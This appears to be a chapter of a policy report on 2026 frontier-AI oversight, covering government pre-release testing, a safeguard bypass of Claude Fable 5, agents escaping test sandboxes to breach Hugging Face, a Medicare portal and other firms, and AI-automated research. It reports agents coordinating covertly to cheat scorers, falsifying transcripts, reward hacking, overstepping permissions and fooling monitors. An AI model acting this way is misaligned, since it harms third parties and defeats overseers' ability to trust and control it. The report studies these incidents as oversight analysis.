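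Meanwhile, the best closed models had moved well beyond Mythos's April result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better-protected simulated network in every completed run. This network had no planted route for an attacker to follow. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

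UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Many of those organisations had been able to use Mythos for only a few months, or not at all.

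## May to December 2026: governments test models before release

In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US government test their models before release. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with few or no safeguards. The agreements allowed CAISI to test on classified systems, and experts from other agencies could take part.

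Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails. Mythos had caused the first alarm, and by May GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so officials could no longer treat the problem as limited to one company's model.

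With these agreements, the government no longer had to rely on a developer's description of its own model. The public gained much less from them, and Reuters reported that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil).

### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set out a procedure for "covered frontier models". Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that was outstanding at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the procedure.

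Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The government helps choose these partners, and they get the model before the public does. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had the model by 8 March at the latest. CISA got it around 10 June, about 94 days later.

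A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued a longer review would slow product releases.

Under the order, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything or warn the people who would need to defend themselves. Other clauses may help those people indirectly. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, confirms them and coordinates repairs.

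The Treasury's clearinghouse collects software flaws, whereas the one that O'Brien and colleagues designed in 2024 would have collected reports of what models can do. A power company can act on a flaw more easily than on a report about a model, but the clearinghouse won't warn it if next month's model will find flaws ten times faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

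The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance, so developers can decline to take part. The rest of the framework is secret. On 4 August, the day companies went to Washington to review it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might participate would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what the government does when a model fails.

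### Amazon's report on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. American officials and UK AISI had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the release.

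Two days after the launch, Amazon called senior officials about a way to get around those safeguards. At least five other companies called too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

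Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that Anthropic believed a report about a safeguard bypass had prompted the directive. It did not mention Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirmed that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon's researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

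In this case the warning came from an outsider, Amazon. Amazon is unusually well placed for an outsider, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it was reporting on a product that was already on public sale. The government acted within about a day, a faster response than any of Anthropic's own warnings had received.

Amazon's warning may not have been correct. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

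A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the company could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. That may explain why officials were angry, but it doesn't show that the bypass was dangerous. Neither the government nor Amazon has published evidence that the bypass let users do anything they couldn't do with weaker models.

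The shutdown also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, although they kept Anthropic's older models. Some American organisations got it back after 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

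Anthropic then proposed that the industry score each bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. A shared scale would have let officials argue on 12 June about how serious the bypass was, rather than whether the company was taking them seriously. But it would only work if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

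### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, including at meetings between Sam Altman and the White House in early June. The White House's cybersecurity and science offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

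OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI says only that it had told the government they were taking part. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

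After an unnamed source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." The denial was formally true, because the June order forbids compulsory clearance. But less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. The government had also just forced the newest models of one of OpenAI's competitors off the market.

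The 13 days gave the government time to test and about 20 companies a head start on everyone else. Since nobody has published what CAISI found, outsiders can't tell whether officials discovered a danger, confirmed OpenAI's own results or wanted more time. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. The objection has some force, since any hospital that wasn't among the 20 companies had to wait for access.

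### Whether the British may test first

After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported a broader restriction, a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.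 UK AISI's public reply, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, neither confirmed nor denied the request. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

Britain would have had less warning if UK AISI had had to wait for the Americans. If the US had used its full 30 days, the delay would have taken up 14% to 25% of the four to seven months by which UK AISI estimates open-weight models trail closed ones. The public could have lost more, because UK AISI publishes much of its research, as it did with Mythos, while the American agencies don't have to publish theirs.

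On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. By 1 December UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help. But the reversal allows developers to share their models and does not require it, so Anthropic can still decline.

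The European Union has more formal power than either country. Since 2 August the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself if their answers are not enough, and order them to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. These powers came too late to help the Commission get access to Mythos Preview in the spring. The AI Office would still have little power over a model available only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September, because such a model is not on the European market.

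### What the testers lack

UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was director of CAISI for only four days before Chris Fall replaced him. The June order gives agencies new work but relies on their existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources they would have to develop the benchmark.

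Developers have offered to fill some of these gaps. After the export controls, Anthropic promised government testers "a significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work alongside them. This should improve elicitation. In 2024, for example, an OpenAI engineer could probably have saved the two institutes some time in dealing with o1's faulty tool use. But the government then depends on a company for the computers and expertise it needs to check that company's claims.

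Time is the other constraint. In the earlier invented example, an agency needed 20 days to prepare its tests and 5 to run them, so a 30-day window would leave 5 days to investigate unexpected results. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. Even extensive testing may leave gaps. Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon still reported a bypass two days after the launch. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find such bypasses.

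### Whether candour pays

A developer that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay its product, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results more vaguely. Suppose a report has probability *p* of delaying the product by *d* days, and each day of delay costs the company *v*. If the company conceals the result, someone discovers it with probability *q*, and the discovery costs *L* in fines, lost customers and official hostility. Financially, the company should report the result only if *pdv* < *qL*.

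In an invented example, a report has a 50% chance of causing a 13-day delay, and each day of delay costs $20 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $130 million. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the loss from being caught, *L*, must exceed $1.3 billion for reporting to cost less than concealment. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is negligible by comparison. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, which is nearly enough even without counting any damage to its reputation.

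Independent testing helps mainly by raising *q*. A company can leave an awkward result out of a briefing, but it can't stop CAISI from finding it with its own tests. Once the model is on sale, customers and competitors can find it too. This works much less well if the company neither runs the test nor submits the model, because then it has no result to conceal. European law requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, but the American procedure is voluntary.

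The two June cases are some evidence that pressure made developers more open, at least at first. On 24 June, 12 days after the order against Anthropic, Altman told OpenAI's staff that a limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. Anthropic responded to its shutdown by promising the government more access and faster notice of serious bypasses and misuse. Both companies evidently decided they would do better by cooperating with the government than by fighting it.

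But neither case was a good test of whether developers benefit from being open with the government. OpenAI showed the government its model and accepted a delay of about two weeks. Anthropic had also given notice and let officials test its safeguards, but it still lost its newest models for almost three weeks because of someone else's report. A third developer might conclude that it should tell the government more, or that it should avoid a reputation for dangerous models. A person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." That attitude would make a company less likely to defy a request, but it wouldn't necessarily make the company look harder for results that could prompt one.

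## July to December 2026: incidents that developers discovered late

In 2026, models escaped from the test environments of several companies, and some of the models broke into other organisations' systems. In the cases with the most complete public dates, the developer found out between nine days and at least six months after the event. These incidents began on the developers' own computers, where they should have their greatest advantage over outsiders because only they hold the logs.

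| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the start | The same day | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days after that | Late September, by Australia's prime minister |
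| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July, 85 to 114 days after the earliest | 27 July, 3 days after that | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | August, at least six months later | By September | September |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also lists Google among the companies whose models escaped. The test took place in May, but the public learned of the incident three to five months later from a press report, and Google confirmed it in September. OpenAI also acknowledged an incident after press coverage. Reuters had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German site, and on 5 September the company admitted that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

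### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI describes as similar in scale and used only internally. The models ran as agents, copies that each worked on their own task with software tools. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters on dangerous requests for the test, and it relied on sandboxes, sealed environments without an internet connection, to contain the agents.

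Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), later worked out much of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another through a server that supplied software to all of them, and used that server as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

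OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what its staff saw beforehand:

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
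- On 5 July, six days before, staff investigated a crash and found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, reported the flaw to the server's maker and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. So its staff saw the behaviour well before anyone outside could have, but misjudged it. The people who responded to the alarms evidently treated them as problems with a test, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how important the message board was.

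Hugging Face detected the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which it had reported to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

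Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were attacking its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of OpenAI's server.

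OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because it found the credentials itself. But an outsider had established, four days before OpenAI did, that AI agents could carry out such an attack on a company's live systems. Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible, though, and only OpenAI could have stopped the test.

### The Medicare portal

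The Medicare breach was much simpler technically, but OpenAI took far longer to report it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

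That was 83 days after the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States, which would make the gap 84 days. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, and knew about it for at least the last 29 without telling the agency.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

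Services Australia had enough information to act once it learned from the email that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, less than six days after the email arrived. At that pace, it would have taken the portal offline by about 18 August if the email had arrived on 12 August. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during the four extra weeks that the portal stayed online.

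Part of the later delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI had trouble finding contacts over GPT-2, and seven years later it still had no better address for a government whose system its agent had entered. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would have helped, but only if OpenAI had chosen to use it in August.

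Officials were also reluctant to tell the public. The security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement", and staff in the minister's office worried that the company might announce the breach first. Both developers and the recipients of their warnings can therefore delay telling the public.

Even so, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have learnt of the breach on its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, in a review that went back to November 2025.

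### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's public admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three happened in tests built by the security firm Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

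In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's invented target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

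Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after it found the incidents, and the public after six. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The long delay came before Anthropic searched the transcripts, which already contained the evidence.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Dario Amodei that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had watched the test environments' network traffic, and how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its container. Anthropic had answered neither question in its first reply and had not released the logs he asked for.

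The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set from runs it had wrongly assumed had no internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case as serious. That partly answers Casar's question about how often this had happened, although outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's search.

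Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation and had written that they thought so. By September Anthropic considered its July explanation too generous. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

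The main evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, with altered evidence about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

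Anthropic wrote that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, more than six weeks before it found the incident. So Anthropic did not see the hazard early, and it misjudged the hazard for several weeks after seeing it.

Anthropic's July explanation was partly wrong because the company published it so soon, which somewhat supports Kwon's point about wanting to establish the facts. But people running a breached system need different information from people judging a model. Services Australia could close its portal without knowing why the agent had attacked it. A developer can therefore tell the victim on the day it finds the breach and spend another month investigating the cause.

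### Why the developers did not know

A developer that records everything its models do has evidence of an incident as soon as it happens, but doesn't know about it until a person or program checks the relevant part of the record and identifies the incident.

Anthropic mostly wasn't reading it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its work on monitoring had concentrated on other things, such as coding agents used by staff, and had missed tests run with outside partners "above all". Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, six of which contain a break-in, and reviews a random 5%. It has about a 26% chance of seeing even one of the six. (The three July incidents involved six runs in all. The sample size is invented.)

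In the wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review. At five minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take more than 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude instead. But an automated reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the old incidents, they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing around it was real. The company says its newer live monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably catch such behaviour.

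The configuration error let the models reach real companies, but Anthropic had little reason to look for real victims because it was confident that the tests were sealed. OpenAI made a related mistake when it left the test running after the June alarm, even though its staff knew by then that agents were misusing the server.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed, which examines the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since many agents discussed what they were doing quite openly. But OpenAI tuned its detection methods after learning what the attack looked like. A day's notice would also have helped only if the staff on call had stopped the test, and they let it continue on 27 June, when they had 14 days' notice.

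OpenAI later found that there had also been signs in training. During one training run for the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become much more common. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. In one example that Axios describes, an agent exploited a flaw to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. Only OpenAI could have seen any of this before July, but it did not measure the trend until after the attack.

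The same problem can affect safeguards. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons. In a risk report on 14 August, it disclosed that these filters had not covered some of its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller risk than the general public, but for eleven months outsiders did not know exactly where the filters applied. They learnt of the gap more than three months after it had closed.

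### What only the developers' records could show

Inside access was still useful. Hugging Face could see what an intruder did on its servers, but it couldn't read the agents' messages to one another or learn that they were trying to cheat on a test. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Without the developers' records, several victims would probably still not know about them, and nobody could have explained why the models behaved as they did.

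OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, examine some of those records. They spent six days in total at its offices, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They praised OpenAI's staff for making time for them during a crisis. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

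The investigators also had to allow for false records. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed tampering aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, an investigator who has only the transcripts needs a way to check them against other logs.

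The investigators concentrated on the last seven of the 18 days open to them, the period that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives for the whole investigation. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before its publication. Because their remit was limited, the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and why they let the test continue in June. Those admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more believable, but they could be incomplete.

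According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets these requirements. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and lasts eight weeks with an option to extend.

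Outside testers can also discover this behaviour themselves if they have access to the model. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which UK AISI had deliberately given it a connection. UK AISI needed access to Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards to discover this, but did not need to have built the model.

Another reason not to give the developers too much credit is that much of what they revealed was harm that their own tests had caused. OpenAI gave a wider and more valuable warning when it told defenders to expect attackers to use groups of cooperating agents deliberately, and to prepare for attacks that need no continuous human direction. It presented some of its findings at a security conference on 5 August and published the technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. This let companies begin reviewing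 their defences without waiting for a criminal to use the method.

### Models held back

Internal tests sometimes revealed a problem before a model was finished. In February Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It had started writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. Only the developer could have caught this so early.

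In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI needed to find this kind of fault before release, and it did. But the public learned of the result from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the news on 28 September, according to Reuters. A company that runs OpenAI's older agents can't tell from a short description of a failed test whether those agents have the same fault.

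On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six more weeks and limit employees' use of it. He argued that without better safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He said the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that Anthropic might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

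The restriction on employees is important because the summer's break-ins all came from models in training or testing, so a delay that applied only to customers would not have prevented them. Anthropic has also begun embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who could check whether the delay was justified.

Both delays cost money, so they are more convincing than a statement that a model is dangerous. In 2019 sceptics could dismiss OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as publicity, but going six weeks without a new product is an expensive way to get publicity. The delays aren't conclusive, since a company might also want time to fix ordinary faults or find enough computing power, as critics suspected with Mythos Preview.

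Anthropic told outsiders more about its reasons than OpenAI did, but the passages that Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay contain no test scores. A hospital's security manager could learn from them that a more capable model was coming and that Anthropic was worried about hacking, but not which attacks it could carry out that Mythos 5 could not, or which of her systems to repair first.

Holding a model back can delay publication of its test results, because system cards and the public summaries that California requires are due only at release. The public may therefore wait longest for results on the models that most worried their developers.

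## June to December 2026: warnings about AI that speeds up AI research

Developers' safety policies also cover models that automate AI research. The concern is a feedback loop in which a model helps build a better successor, which then does more of the work on the next one. If the loop is strong enough, dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could arrive much faster than anyone can prepare for them.

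Outsiders can't test whether AI is speeding up AI research as UK AISI tested Mythos Preview for hacking. Anyone with access to a model can measure how well it writes research code, but the hazard depends on how much of a company's research the model does, how many copies the company runs, and whether its progress speeds up as a result. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't reveal this and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball predicted that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and probably not as one recognisable event. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that the incentive to build models that speed up AI research may be especially strong because their danger is less apparent than that of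 models that can do harm directly.

Outsiders can still see how quickly released models improve, and that is enough for some forecasts. In May, Jack Clark, who runs the Anthropic Institute, put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026), but he based this forecast on public information. Inside information is more useful for finding out whether the loop of AI improving AI has already started and how strong it is.

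### What the developers measured

In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

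Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI. The grades can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a model goes from doing 45% of each task to 55%, all of those tasks could move up to AL4 at once, even though the model is only slightly more useful.

The index doesn't measure speed either. Suppose 26% of the work used to take 26% of the working time, and Claude now does it instantly. If the other 74% takes as long as before, research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double its pace, the company would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. Claude's help with those tasks might achieve that, but the index doesn't measure whether it does. The remaining work was already holding Anthropic back by June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people reviewing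 Claude's code had become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The figure counts all the hours agents work, including any spent on bad ideas. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

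OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents would presumably need more help with tasks that take days. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but OpenAI noted that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. It also said that agents did hardly any high-level planning and that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures.

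### A calmer reading of the same figures

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, concluded in September that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the original one and then stop. A loop that has to become five to ten times stronger to reach *r* = 1 has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25%. (Naam's own model may be more complicated.)

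Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed that agents could automate only short pieces of research. Naam also expected each gain in ability to speed up research by less than the last, and further progress to need far more computing power and money. Finally, he saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagreed with the last point, but they found that each unit of progress was costing more, and their economic model suggested that new ideas in AI research were getting harder to find.

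Naam and OpenAI mostly disagreed about what the figures implied for the future. Both accepted that agents needed a lot of human help with longer tasks. Once a developer has published its data, outsiders can interpret it as well as the developer can, and Naam had no product to promote. However, his claim that progress had not accelerated depended on models the public could see, and by September Anthropic had better models that the public could not see.

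### Whether progress had doubled

Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Anthropic therefore has to decide for itself when it needs these costly measures.

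In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this hazard. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

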